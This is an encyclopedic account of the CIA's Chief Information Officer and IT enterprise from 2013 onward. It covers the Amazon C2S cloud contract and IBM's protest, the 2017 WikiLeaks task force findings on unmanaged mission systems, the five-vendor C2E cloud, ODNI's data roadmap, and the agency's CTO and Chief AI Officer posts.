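# The CIA's Chief Information Officer and IT enterprise

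## The CIO's office and the first commercial cloud, 2013 to 2019

The Chief Information Officer (CIO) of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs the agency's computer systems and its worldwide communications network. According to Potomac Officers Club's *La'Naia Jones*, a profile of a later CIO, the CIO is responsible for all of the agency's IT systems and IT staff. The CIO has also served as director of the Information Technology Enterprise (ITE), the CIA organisation that builds and runs shared IT. The CIA (2024) calls this a "dual-hatted role". The CIO therefore represents IT across the whole agency but manages only the shared part of it. Operational units have long built and run their own systems, which the agency calls mission IT, and it is much less clear how much authority the CIO has had over them.

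Title 40 of the U.S. Code requires the CIO of any executive agency to advise the agency's head on buying and managing IT, develop a "sound, secure, and integrated" IT architecture, and promote the efficient management of information. National security systems, which include any government system whose use involves intelligence activities, are exempt from most of the Code's chapter on IT purchasing, but the section on CIOs still applies to them. Some stricter rules, such as the one that makes information management the CIO's primary duty, apply only to certain listed agencies, which do not include the CIA.

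### The Directorate of Digital Innovation

For most of the CIA's history, its digital work was spread across several directorates. John Brennan, then the CIA's director, changed this on 1 October 2015 by creating the Directorate of Digital Innovation (DDI). The Washington Times (2015) reported that it was the agency's first new directorate in more than 50 years. It joined the four existing directorates, for analysis, operations, science and technology, and support. The same reorganisation created ten "mission centers", which combined staff from all the directorates to work on a region or a threat.

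*Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024), the CIA's own account of DDI, says the directorate covers IT, data, artificial intelligence, cyber collection, cyber defence and open-source intelligence (intelligence from public material such as foreign broadcasts and social media). Some of these units were much older than the directorate. The open-source staff trace their origins to a service that began monitoring foreign radio in February 1941, before the CIA existed. DDI's first head was Andrew Hallman, a career analyst who had once briefed President George W. Bush. Roll Call's *CIA Undergoes Major Reorganization*, quoting The Washington Post, reported that CIA veterans who otherwise supported the changes disliked the new acronyms and the money spent on management consultants.

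A CIA spokesman confirmed in The Record's *The Central Intelligence Agency has a new CIO* that the CIO and ITE director worked within DDI. This arrangement lasted until the directorate became the Directorate of Mission Systems in 2026. The agency's "Digital C-Suite" included the CIO and two other senior officials, the Chief Data Officer and the Chief Information Security Officer. The CIA created the Chief Data Officer post and an Agency Data Office when it set up the directorate. The Chief Information Security Officer leads cybersecurity across the agency's IT and, according to a CIA statement reported in Security Magazine's *Rich Baich named CISO at the CIA*, works closely with the CIO. In 2019 the agency reorganised how it manages intelligence data, aiming to let any officer with a valid need find the data while keeping it protected.

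In its 2024 account, the CIA wrote that combining these offices had given them "a more direct impact on all IT work happening across the Agency", but it gave no example. An internal inquiry from 2017 suggested otherwise for the directorate's first years.

### The Amazon contract

The CIA's move to a commercial cloud began before DDI. A cloud provider runs large pools of servers and rents out computing and storage, so customers pay for what they use instead of buying their own machines. According to GovCon Wire, the CIA first based its cloud strategy on small private clouds. In 2011 the leaders of the intelligence community, then made up of 17 organisations, argued over whether to keep building such systems or buy one. A former intelligence official told Nextgov for *Daring Deal* (2014) that cost was a factor but not the leading one. The community was already spending about $8 billion a year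 on IT and could have paid for its own system, but it lacked the pace of the commercial market. "We decided we needed to buy innovation," the official said.

The result was Commercial Cloud Services (C2S). The fullest public description of it is in *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that also hears complaints about federal contract awards. The CIA wanted a company that already ran a large public cloud to install and operate a copy of it on government premises. Agencies could use infrastructure as a service, where the provider manages the network, storage and servers, and the agency supplies everything from the operating system up. They could also use platform as a service, where the provider manages the operating system too, and the agency supplies only its applications and data. The cloud also had to scale automatically,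 adding or removing computing power as an application's workload changed, so that agencies would not have to estimate their peak demand and order capacity in advance.

Unlike an ordinary commercial cloud, C2S ran on the "high side", classified networks with no connection to the internet, and agencies reached it through the intelligence community's own network. Amazon owned and maintained the machines, according to Nextgov, and its engineers could add improvements from the company's public cloud, which had received more than 200 in the previous year. Administrators could restrict access to each piece of information based on the user's identity, and the system logged all activity. The National Security Agency ran a separate cloud, and officials expected the two to complement each other.

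The CIA issued its request for bids in June 2012, and five companies answered. Microsoft and AT&T protested against the terms, and the CIA rewrote them. On 14 February 2013 it chose Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, over IBM and a third finalist. Press reports put the deal at up to $600 million over as long as ten years. GAO, working from the solicitation, gave $600 million as the maximum for the base period alone, with two options of three and two years. Both figures are ceilings and do not show what the CIA spent. The CIA evaluated Amazon's price for a set of sample orders at $148.1 million over five years, against $93.9 million for IBM. It rated Amazon's technical approach well above IBM's, and the official who made the choice judged the better service worth the extra $54 million.

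IBM protested to GAO on 26 February 2013 and won in part. One complaint concerned a sample order for processing 100 terabytes of data on a large cluster of machines. Amazon had priced a year of continuous processing. IBM had first done the same, but its final bid priced a single run, and the CIA scaled that figure up to a year's worth of runs to compare the bids. GAO objected that the comparison had no common basis because nobody knew how many runs Amazon's price covered. It also found that the CIA, after choosing Amazon, had let the company narrow a promise of virus-free software from all software under the contract to only the software Amazon developed and provided itself. GAO recommended that the CIA reopen the competition, and the CIA agreed.

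Amazon sued to stop this. On 7 October 2013 Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled in its favour, and the written opinion followed in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (2013). Wheeler held that IBM "lacked any chance of winning", so neither of the faults GAO had found could have changed the outcome. He also thought IBM had probably created the pricing dispute on purpose, as a fallback in case it lost. IBM strongly denied this. GAO and the court disagreed about almost everything else, but both accepted the CIA's central technical criticism that IBM had not clearly shown its existing cloud could automatically scale applications that customers brought with them. IBM withdrew from the dispute at the end of October, as Russell-Kraft reported in *IBM Backs Out Of $600M CIA Cloud Contract Row With Amazon* (2013).

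Jeanne Tisinger was CIO when the CIA awarded the C2S contract, although Doug Wolfe is the CIO most often associated with it. In March 2013, before the deal was public, Tisinger told a technology council in Virginia that the agency was working with companies like Amazon, according to GovCon Wire. Gus Hunt, then chief technology officer (the CIA created its present post of that name in 2022), said "I led basically the C2S deal" in SiliconANGLE's *CIA's former CTO reveals reasons for the agency's transition to cloud* (2018).

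Wolfe was responsible for bringing the cloud into service and explaining it. In June 2014 he gave the agency's first public remarks on the contract, at a symposium that Amazon held in Washington. He admitted that such a speech was "not something we have traditionally done". Nextgov's *CIA CIO Opens Up About Amazon Cloud* (2014) reported that he said the planners had been trying to answer "How do we keep up?" and called C2S one of the most important technology purchases in recent history. He expected it to open that summer and to need a few more months before it was robust. It was online by early August, according to an anonymous source cited in Sverdlik's *CIA's Amazon Private Cloud Now Online* (2014). The agency disclosed little else, and both the CIA and Amazon declined to describe the cloud's capabilities to Nextgov's reporter.

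### John Edwards and the case for the cloud

In 2015 or 2016, John Edwards succeeded Wolfe, who moved to another senior job in the agency. The CIA (2019) wrote that its leaders asked Edwards to return as CIO in 2015, while Defense One's *CIA's Cloud is 'Pretty Close' to Invincible, CIO Says* (2017) dated his start to 2016. Edwards had spent 14 years at the agency as a communications and technical operations officer and five as chief of staff to its executive director. He left in 2003 and worked at two start-ups. According to ExecutiveGov, he had also been a consultant at Accenture and an executive at Agilex Technologies, an IT company that Accenture's federal business bought in 2015.

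On 14 June 2017 Edwards told another Amazon conference that the C2S deal was "the best decision we've ever made". Nextgov's *CIA CIO* (2017) reported the figures he gave in support. The CIA had once needed 180 days to set up a single server. Virtualisation, which lets one physical machine do the work of several, had cut that to 60 days, and C2S had cut it to minutes. Cloud use across the intelligence community was growing by 208 percent a year, and more than 4,000 developers worked in it. According to Defense One, an Amazon official added that the community's computing capacity had grown by 1,400 percent in three years.

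Edwards described software buying in the most detail. Under the old process, the agency surveyed the market and bought a product, and nine months could pass before anyone tried it on real data. If it failed, the agency started again. C2S included a classified version of Amazon's online marketplace, stocked with products that had already been vetted. A developer could download one in minutes, test it on the agency's data, and lease or delete it. The marketplace held about 100 applications, with another 70 on the way.

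The GAO ruling and the court's opinion confirm what kind of system the CIA bought, and any commercial cloud can set up servers on demand, so the claim of minutes is easy to believe. The 180 days and the nine months are Edwards's own figures for the old way of working. His figure of minutes for software covers only products already in the marketplace, and neither report of the speech gives a time for the vetting that comes first. The growth rates came from the customer and the supplier at the supplier's event, and without the starting numbers they are little help in judging how much of the community's work had moved. Earlier praise in Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015) also drew on remarks at a conference that Amazon sponsored.

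Edwards made his boldest claim about security, saying he would never call anything in the cyber world totally invincible, "but this is pretty close". He reasoned that the CIA had taken a cloud that Amazon had already hardened, cut it off from the internet and placed it behind the agency's "guards, gates and guns". The contract required a formal security assessment under the intelligence community's rules, and Amazon's bid had passed the CIA's security evaluation. But that evaluation was of a proposal, and the CIA has published no test of the finished system. Guards and an air gap protect mainly against outsiders and do much less against an employee who already has access. When Edwards spoke, the CIA had known for three months that it had lost a great deal of data to such an employee.

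### The leak report and mission IT

On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it held hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. An agency task force investigated and reported to the director on 17 October. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the leak the largest data loss in the agency's history. The task force assessed that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. Investigators could not tell exactly what had been taken because the network did not monitor what its users did and kept no robust audit records. The CIA learned of the theft only from the WikiLeaks announcement, about a year after it happened. The task force wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known.

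The network was a mission system, which the task force defined as one that a mission component of the agency manages for itself. The task force wrote that the CIA had for years built and operated such systems "outside the purview and governance of enterprise IT", on the grounds that missions needed particular functions quickly. It accepted that this "shadow IT" often served a valid purpose, but objected that the owners of mission systems could decide how, or whether, to police themselves. On this network, users shared administrators' passwords and could access old data indefinitely, and there were no effective controls on removable storage. Yet the network had formal security approval and met every agency requirement in force at the time.

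The task force's most important finding for the CIO's office was that the CIA had failed "to empower any single officer" to make sure that all its information systems were secure when built and stayed secure afterwards. "Because no one had that ability, no one was accountable," it wrote. The CIO was formally responsible for every system in the agency, and the law called for a secure and integrated architecture, but on the task force's account neither the CIO nor anyone else had the power to carry out that duty across mission systems. The creation of DDI had not solved the problem, although by the CIA's own account the Center for Cyber Intelligence belonged to the same directorate as the CIO.

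These findings are a reason not to read Edwards's speech as a description of the CIA's IT as a whole, but they do not show that he was wrong about the cloud. The released text does not mention C2S or the post of Chief Information Officer, and large parts of the report remain secret. The task force gave the enterprise side some credit, describing the CIA as "an early leader" in securing its shared systems, and traced the failure to mission systems that lacked the same safeguards. The cloud may well have been as safe as Edwards said, but it could not protect data that a unit kept somewhere else. The task force believed that the agency would not have noticed a theft from the "vast majority" of its mission systems either.

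The public could not make this comparison until June 2020. Senator Ron Wyden obtained the redacted text from the Justice Department after it had been used as evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. SecurityWeek reported that a CIA spokesman would not discuss the report and said only that the agency works to use the best technology against changing threats.

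Edwards addressed shadow IT in public while the report was still secret. In 2018 he described a new way of working borrowed from McDonald's. FedTech's *CIA Turns to Fast Food for IT Innovation, and FBI Takes Note* (2018) reported that he had invited a McDonald's executive to the CIA to explain how separately owned restaurants all make the same hamburger from the same recipe. The CIA's mission areas would likewise get more freedom over their own IT while keeping to a common standard. According to FedScoop's *How CIO John Edwards modeled CIA's IT security after McDonald's*, his reason was that trying to control every IT team in the agency would often drive them to build unapproved systems in secret.

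This is a sensible reading of the problem, since the task force had found that units acted independently to move faster. But the remedy is gentler than the one the task force's findings suggest. A franchise works because the parent company can inspect a restaurant and revoke its licence, and the task force had found that no CIA officer had comparable power over mission systems. The public record does not show whether Edwards gained any such power.

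### Data, platforms and Edwards's promotion

By the end of 2018 Edwards was talking less about the cloud and more about what the agency would do with it. "Data is the new tip of the spear," he told a conference in Washington on 4 December, according to FedTech's *CIA CIO Sees Data as the 'Tip of the Spear' in Intelligence* (2018). He argued that intelligence services had worked with scarce information for most of history but now had too much, in many formats, including false material that adversaries had planted. The CIA would need artificial intelligence and machine learning to sift it, but judgement would stay with the analysts. "There's not an app for rational thinking," he said. The agency would also increasingly have to analyse data securely in the field.

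Much of Edwards's speech dealt with checking that data is valid, complete and consistent across the intelligence community, which has to happen before data scientists can learn anything from it. He called this "a lot of work" (FedScoop, *CIO Edwards pushes for data-savvy CIA workforce*, 2018). He wanted the whole workforce to become more skilled with data, and the specialists even more so. He also wanted the community's agencies to connect their platforms through a common reference architecture, a shared design that would leave each agency some freedom to choose its own tools.

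These were mostly aims, so outside evidence could confirm little. The one result Edwards claimed was that mixed teams of targeters, analysts, developers and data scientists had "produced amazing results", but FedTech's report includes no example. He also asked for faster ways to buy technology without locking the CIA into any one company's proprietary products. Only 18 months earlier, he had praised a single-supplier contract as the agency's best decision. The CIA's next big cloud contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), went to five companies in 2020.

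Edwards had left the CIO's office by then. The Cipher Brief reported in January 2019 that he would become Deputy Chief Operating Officer, and the CIA announced the appointment on 18 March. The Cipher Brief wrote that the job was, by some calculations, the fourth most senior in the agency. He held it until he retired at the end of September 2021, when the CIA (2021) named Maura Burns to replace him.

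## Several cloud suppliers, data and AI readiness under Gallina and Jones, from 2019

Juliane Gallina, a partner and vice president at IBM's federal business, was due to succeed Edwards as CIO on 1 April 2019, according to i360Gov's *CIA announces new chief information officer*. IBM had lost the contest to build the CIA's first commercial cloud. Gallina stayed about two and a half years, then became associate deputy director of DDI. Executive Gov (2022), citing her LinkedIn account, put the move six months before the CIA named the next CIO, which places it around October 2021. MeriTalk reported that her new job still covered enterprise IT, along with cybersecurity and AI. She became head of the directorate in February 2024.

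La'Naia Jones became CIO in late February 2022. The Record first reported her appointment in March, without naming anyone who had run the office between Gallina and Jones. A career official, Jones had joined the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, in 2002, according to the NSA (2020). By 2020 she was acting CIO for the intelligence community at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the community's agencies. She then became the NSA's deputy CIO, overseeing IT investments and purchasing. The intelligence community had no permanent CIO until Adele Merritt took the post a week before Jones's appointment, according to FedScoop's *CIA appoints La’Naia Jones as chief information officer*.

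Public sources do not show whether Jones was still CIO at the end of 2026. The latest evidence is Executive Mosaic's *La'Naia Jones*, a profile for the company's 2026 Wash100 award, given each year to influential people in government contracting. The profile, which has no exact date, calls her CIO and announces her as a keynote speaker at a conference on 24 September. On 3 September, *CIA Executive Director to Keynote 2026 Intel Summit* (Host, 2026) named the agency's executive director, Dustin Gard-Weiss, as a keynote speaker at the same event. A conference can have several keynote speakers, so this does not indicate that Jones had left.

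### Five suppliers instead of one

The largest known change of Gallina's term was Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E). In 2020 the CIA brought Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle into the contract, according to The Stack. Procurement documents from 2019 suggested a value in the "tens of billions" of dollars over 15 years. Even $20 billion would average more than $1.3 billion a year, over twice what C2S allowed for its entire base period. The C2E estimate was also a planning figure, not actual spending.

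C2E lets the five companies compete for work from agencies across the intelligence community. An agency that needs storage for satellite images, for example, or a cluster of machines to train a model, can compare their offers, whereas under C2S it had only one supplier.

The fullest official explanation for wanting several suppliers is in ODNI's *Vision for the IC Information Environment* (2024), an IT roadmap that more than 100 technical leaders from across the community helped to write. It argues that each company has its own strengths, and that agencies should be able to pick "the right cloud for the right problem". Edwards had given another reason in 2018, when he asked for ways to buy technology without tying the CIA to one company's products. Competition should also help lower prices, though the roadmap bases its argument on capability.

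The same roadmap describes the main drawback of C2E. The five suppliers "are competitors, not teaming partners", and none has an obvious reason to help customers use a rival's service. An agency that keeps its data in one company's cloud and wants to analyse it with an AI service in another's may have to copy the data, translate its access rules into the second system and get the new arrangement through a security assessment. Much of that work would not arise with a single cloud. ODNI warned that such problems could have "significant mission and cost implications" if agencies did not address them.

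ODNI proposed to deal with this in three steps. By fiscal year 2025, agencies would have a tool or method for choosing between suppliers. By 2026, they would have guidance on letting applications in one cloud use data in another. By 2027, the community would carry out a plan for all its clouds, which would include pressing suppliers to offer equivalent services at every level of classification. Equivalent services matter for AI because an analyst working on classified networks cannot use a tool that a company sells only on its unclassified cloud.

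Oracle has since made deals to run its databases inside the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could make some data easier to use across clouds. The Stack doubted that this would be enough, because the intelligence community's divisions are also cultural and regulatory. Amazon announced a $1 billion incentive programme in 2026 to help intelligence agencies move to the cloud, and the CIA plans to use it, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). The programme may speed up the move, but it could also draw work back to Amazon, which had the contract to itself before 2020.

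### Jones on security, remote sites and AI

Jones has described her priorities mainly at industry events. In 2024 she appeared on stage with Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, at the company's CloudWorld conference in Las Vegas. The Stack called it a rare public outing and noted that she gave little detail about the CIA's infrastructure or its problems. Oracle was competing for the agency's work at the time, so neither speaker had much reason to dwell on the problems.

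Security came first in her account. She called it a "shared mission space" that was too big for the agency to handle alone, and said the cyber landscape was "getting worse and worse" and the CIA was moving from "a kinetic to a cybersecurity" mission ("kinetic" is the military's word for physical force). Putting security first can delay useful AI tools, because each system needs a security authorisation before it can run on agency networks, and agencies do not always accept the evidence behind one another's approvals. ODNI wanted to replace the one-time approval with a continuous one, in which software monitors a system and scores its risk while officials still make the final decision. This would suit AI tools better because they change often.

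Less classified networks are a particular worry. ODNI expected intelligence officers to do more remote work on them and developers to write more of their software there, and it warned that both changes would give adversaries new openings. The community prefers to build software on unclassified networks and then move it to classified ones, so an intruder who tampers with the code early might reach systems that have no internet connection. In November 2026 hackers breached an unclassified system of the CIA and ODNI, as DiMolfetta reported in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026). One of his sources said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems.

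Jones has presented the cloud as a way to get computing power to remote places. At a Potomac Officers Club forum in 2024 she called C2E a "gateway for other edge solutions", the edge being any site far from the main data centres. At CloudWorld she said the CIA wanted data to inform daily decisions even in places with only one or two people. A small station with a poor connection cannot send every question to a distant data centre, so it needs some computing power of its own and an AI model small enough to run on it. ODNI's target for building the necessary infrastructure, such as regional computing sites, was fiscal year 2028, eight years after the C2E award.

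Jones named ordinary uses for AI. "We're no different than others," she said at CloudWorld, where she asked for translation, summaries and the ability to look through large amounts of raw data. She also mentioned cyber work, supply chains and finance. She has stressed human oversight, and told the 2024 forum that the agency was using AI "to meet the mission, not become the Matrix". This oversight requires staff who know the subject well enough to catch a bad translation or a summary that omits the important part, so a shortage of trained people would limit how much AI the agency could safely use.

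Automation was another of her early priorities, according to Executive Mosaic. ODNI argued that it would save staff time on finished intelligence reports, which take a great deal of labour to produce. It expected AI to cut some of the tasks from days or weeks to minutes or seconds, leaving analysts more time for work that needs human judgement, but gave no measurements from any agency to support this.

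### Data that an AI tool cannot find

Jones has said the intelligence community's "next big milestone" is being able to "normalize, rationalize and understand" very large amounts of data. Normalising data means recording the same kind of fact in the same way everywhere, so that a date or a person's name has one format. Rationalising it means, roughly, clearing up duplicates and deciding which version counts. Edwards made much the same point in 2018.

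The 2024 roadmap suggests that the community still had much work to do on its data. ODNI wrote that too much of it was "stove-piped", or held in separate systems where others, sometimes even in the same agency, could not access or reuse it. Data often took on the classification of the system that held it, regardless of its own sensitivity. Agencies also did not tag and catalogue their data systematically. Even analysts with every necessary clearance spent a lot of time searching one protected store after another.

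These admissions are unusually frank, and they are credible because the agencies' own technical leaders helped write them. But the writers were also arguing for more investment in IT, which gave them a reason to stress the gaps. They did not rank the agencies, so the CIA's data may have been in better or worse condition than the other agencies' data.

An invented example shows why this matters for AI. An analyst asks a search tool which ships a certain company sent to a certain port in March. The agency holds three items that together would answer the question:

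- An officer's report names the company and its agent at the port.
- A database on a separate network lists every arrival by the ship's registration number.
- A photograph shows the ship at the quay, but the file has only a number for a name, with no place, no date and no label showing who may see it.

The tool finds the report, which is on the same network and contains the right words. It has no connection to the database. It can reach the photograph, but nothing in the file matches the name of the port or the month. The photograph also has no access label, so the tool cannot tell whether this analyst may see it, and a properly designed tool has to leave it out. The tool then writes a fluent answer from one report, and the analyst has no way to tell that two more sources exist.

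A better model would solve part of this. Current models can describe a photograph or pick out the names in a document, so they could add many of the missing tags. But a model cannot tell from a picture which officers have permission to see it, and it cannot search a network it isn't connected to. People have to decide on permissions and connections, and often different agencies have to agree.

The state of the data may also explain how Jones could report wide use of AI only a year after the roadmap. "We're really using [AI] at all aspects of the agency," she told Fed Gov Today in June 2025, according to Executive Mosaic, citing cybersecurity, finance and human resources. She said the CIA combined its own tools with commercial ones, and credited C2E with supplying the computing power and access to data. The profile gives no figures for users, tools or results. Her claim is still compatible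 with the roadmap, because the CIA could use AI for tasks like finance, personnel and translation without being able to search its intelligence holdings as a whole. Finance and personnel records usually sit in a few systems with fixed formats, and an officer who wants a translation already has the document.

The roadmap's remedies cover each of the things that AI tools need.

| What AI tools need | What ODNI proposed | Target (fiscal year) |
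|---|---|---|
| Tagged and catalogued data | Guidance and tools for managing data throughout its life, and a common reference architecture | 2026 |
| Access to separate systems | Standards and services that let any user with the right clearances find data in sensitive stores | 2026 |
| Computing power | More high-performance computing capacity | 2026 |
| Networks | Wider coverage and more capacity on the community's network | 2028 |
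| Security approvals | A faster process for cloud services, then automated recommendations to the officials who decide | 2027, then 2030 |
| Trained staff | A list of critical skills, with incentives to recruit and keep people who have them | 2027 |
| Shared AI services | A common store of models, and training data | 2026 to 2030 |

Most of the early targets are for guidance, standards and tools, and an agency could have all of these while most of its data remained untagged. ODNI's call for full data management focuses on newly collected and newly acquired data. Tagging a report when an officer files it is fairly easy, but tagging decades of old files is a much larger job, and the roadmap does not estimate its size or cost. ODNI called the document a vision and did not require any agency to act on it.

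Some of the separation also has a good reason. The 2016 theft of the CIA's hacking tools came from a single network, and an employee with the same access to connected systems could take far more. ODNI's answer was "zero trust", a design in which the system checks every request for data, including requests from people already inside the network. It hoped this would make any breach effectively a "non-event". But it aimed to make data in the sensitive stores easier to find by fiscal year 2026 and to enforce zero trust inside them by 2028. An agency that kept to both dates would spend about two years opening up its most sensitive data before the full protection was in place.

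## The Chief Technology Officer and the AI leadership posts beside the CIO, from 2022

On 29 April 2022, about two months after La'Naia Jones became CIO, CIA director William Burns appointed Nand Mulchandani as Chief Technology Officer (CTO). The CIA (2022) called him its "first-ever" CTO, although Gus Hunt had used the title at the time of the Amazon contract. Mulchandani's job was to make sure the agency used the newest technology and to look ahead to what would come next. He said he would also help build a comprehensive technology strategy. The CIO remained responsible for running networks and computer systems.

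Burns said that he had made technology a priority since his confirmation and that the new post was "a very important part of that effort". After taking over in early 2021, he had added China to the agency's core priorities and set up a mission center for technology and other problems that cross borders. He wanted the CIA to study other countries' technology as well as improve its own. Mulchandani said Burns had made technology a major intelligence objective (The Washington Times, 2024). Fast Company wrote that several former officers thought the CIA had been slow to adopt new technology.

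### Mulchandani's account of the job

Mulchandani had spent more than two decades in Silicon Valley, where he co-founded or ran four start-ups. He then became CTO and acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He spent most of his first year at the CIA on the technology strategy, and gave his first interview as CTO in March 2023 to *The Langley Files*, the CIA's podcast.

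Mulchandani described the job as combining two conflicting ways of working. Spies traditionally build small, targeted tools that leave few traces, while software companies succeed through "scale, scale, scale". A shared tool costs less per user and improves faster, but an enemy who discovers it once may be able to recognise every operation that uses it. He wanted the agency to gain the benefits of scale without losing the methods that set it apart from its rivals. He did not explain which systems the agency would share under the strategy.

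Mulchandani called his function an "all Agency technology play" and spoke mostly about bringing people together. His staff took over a space with about 400 small rooms, removed nearly all the walls, and invited officers from different directorates and mission centers to talks and open meetings. This may have helped units learn what others were building. But he did not mention the CIO or any power to approve systems, stop purchases or make units share tools.

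The one large AI product Mulchandani discussed in public was Osiris, a tool like ChatGPT that works on public and commercially available material. *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA* (Bajak, 2024) listed it among the projects he oversaw and reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 intelligence agencies used it. They used it mainly to summarise, because an open-source analyst cannot read all the media the CIA collects in a day. Analysts still had to cite their data and explain their conclusions. Mulchandani compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" who might prompt a new idea but should not be trusted with precise calculations.

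He called Osiris "an absolute home run". The number of users partly supports this, but it does not show whether analysts' work became more accurate or how often the summaries left out something important. Open-source material is also the easiest place for the CIA to start, since much of it is unclassified and many analysts are allowed to see it. Mulchandani said the harder problem was connecting systems that the agency keeps apart, often for legal rather than security reasons.

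MeriTalk reporter Perez wrote that Mulchandani left on 21 June 2025, exactly three years after he was sworn in. The Hoover Institution, a Stanford University research centre that made him a visiting fellow, says he still advises the CIA. The CIA does not appear to have publicly named a successor, so the post may be vacant or may have been filled without an announcement.

### The Office of Artificial Intelligence

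The CIA's AI office is older than the CTO post. Lakshmi Raman, the Chief AI Officer (CAIO), told the CIA's *The Langley Files* in March 2024 that her office had opened in January 2021 and that her job was to lead the agency's AI strategy and put it into practice. Raman already had experience in the CIO's area of work, having joined the CIA in 2002 as a software developer, managed enterprise IT projects and later run data science for the whole agency.

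Her strategy originally had three pillars:

- **AI as an intelligence topic:** collecting and analysing information on how adversaries plan to use AI.
- **AI as a mission enabler:** using AI in the CIA's own work.
- **AI governance and evaluation:** a process for deciding how the agency adopts AI tools and for holding people accountable.

Raman gave the same three pillars at a Vanderbilt University summit in April 2025. She later announced a fourth, direct support for the CIA's core missions of analysis, intelligence collection, covert action and counterintelligence. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* described the older pillar on the CIA's own use of AI as improving internal operations, so the addition separates AI for spying and analysis from AI for running the organisation. Raman wanted AI to be "available all the time" in officers' daily workflows,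 and no longer accessible mainly to data scientists and developers.

Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* reported that the office had also created a central platform for deploying AI models and a searchable repository of tools and datasets, and had helped to set up an internal AI Learning Center. At the same summit, Raman said that the CIA already had generative AI on its top secret systems. It helped analysts summarise, search and come up with assumptions that would count against their own arguments, according to The Washington Times (2025).

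Israel Soong is Raman's deputy. *Israel Soong*, a biography from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), an industry and government association, says his task is to "champion, orchestrate, and integrate" AI across the CIA. He came from the operational side, having held several overseas posts and managed strategy and investment in the Center for Cyber Intelligence. In MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*, he said the agency had hundreds of AI projects, had taught AI literacy to thousands of officers, and could sometimes offer users a new model within seven to ten days of its release. These figures measure activity, and although Soong also spoke of "significant benefits" to the intelligence mission, he gave no example with a measured result.

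### Who holds the AI posts now

Raman appeared in public as CAIO during 2025, and Soong as deputy in January 2026. Public sources do not show whether either still held the post at the end of 2026. The office's place in the organisation is also uncertain. In March 2024 Raman said she worked for Gallina, by then head of DDI. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), the CIA's director described DDI's change into the Directorate of Mission Systems but did not mention the CAIO or the CTO, or say where the AI office had gone.

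The federal basis for such posts has changed too. The 2024 national security memorandum NSM-25 called for chief AI officers in agencies that do national security work. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded and replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The new memorandum does not mention chief AI officers and makes agency heads responsible for the lawful use of AI. It also ordered a new governance policy for AI in national security systems within 90 days, or by early September 2026, and that policy could call for such officers again.

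The repeal did not abolish the CIA's post. Raman already held the title in March 2024, when she described the 2024 memorandum as forthcoming, and her office had existed for three years by then. But the repeal removed an outside reason to keep the post if a director ever wanted to merge it with another.

### How Gallina fitted the posts together

Gallina gave her fullest public account of the arrangement when she appeared with Raman on the podcast. She said that the staff's technical skill held DDI's many functions together. With so many, she argued, the directorate could easily become absorbed in urgent daily needs, so it needed a constant goal to guide its investments. She called AI that "North Star", meaning a partnership in which an officer and a machine achieve more than either could alone.

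Gallina described a shared aim but did not say how the CIO, the CTO and the CAIO divided decisions. Both the CIO and the CAIO worked in her directorate, so she could settle disagreements between them over computing power or money. She had also been CIO herself and knew what an AI project would require of the agency's systems. CIA's *Creating the Future of Intelligence with DDI* described human-machine teaming as starting with data, followed by AI. Mulchandani's place is less clear, because he described an agency-wide role and neither he nor the CIA said whom he reported to.

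| Post | Decides | Runs | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO | IT architecture, by law; power over mission IT unclear | Shared IT and the global communications network | Worked within DDI until 2026; direct superior: no public source |
| CTO | Led work on the technology strategy; power to enforce it: no public source | A CTO office; oversaw Osiris in 2024 | No public source |
| CAIO | AI strategy and the process for governing AI; power to block a tool: no public source | Office of Artificial Intelligence, with its model platform and repository | Head of DDI in 2024; since the reorganisation: no public source |

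Public sources show who writes a strategy and who builds a platform. The main gap is who can forbid an operational unit to run its own AI tool.

### The AI stack and the IT stack

Soong and Larry Taxson, the CIA's Digital Capabilities Delivery Executive, discussed the practical side at an INSA event in January 2026. According to ClearanceJobs, Taxson's main point was that the AI stack depends on the IT stack. A "stack" is a set of technologies in which each layer depends on the one below. If the network drops a report or a database cannot pass it on, even an excellent model will never receive it.

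One of his examples was retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model answers from documents that a search system finds for it. It normally works like this:

1. The network carries a new report from wherever an officer filed it to a central system.
2. A data pipeline, software that moves and prepares data automatically, divides the report into passages and records the source of each one and who may read it.
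3. A small model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
4. When an analyst asks a question, the system turns that into a vector too and fetches the closest passages that the analyst has permission to read.
5. A language model writes an answer from those passages and cites them.

Most of the work happens before the language model generates any text. Gallina had insisted that analysts be able to trace machine-generated claims to their source material, and step 5 can meet that requirement only if the pipeline recorded the source in step 2.

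Taxson also wanted "models as a service", in which one team runs a model on shared computers and other units' programs send it requests, so the other units do not have to install, secure and update their own copies. He hoped to share other components the same way, and to stop building a new application for every dataset.

Soong used the phrase "lab to factory" for how a good idea should spread. Officers close to a mission try out a tool locally, and if it works, the agency rebuilds it on a shared platform for everyone. Taxson supported local experiments but warned that the CIA could not afford a thousand custom tools that did nearly the same thing. Running several large models over long streams of data is expensive, and each duplicate tool repeats some of the same processing.

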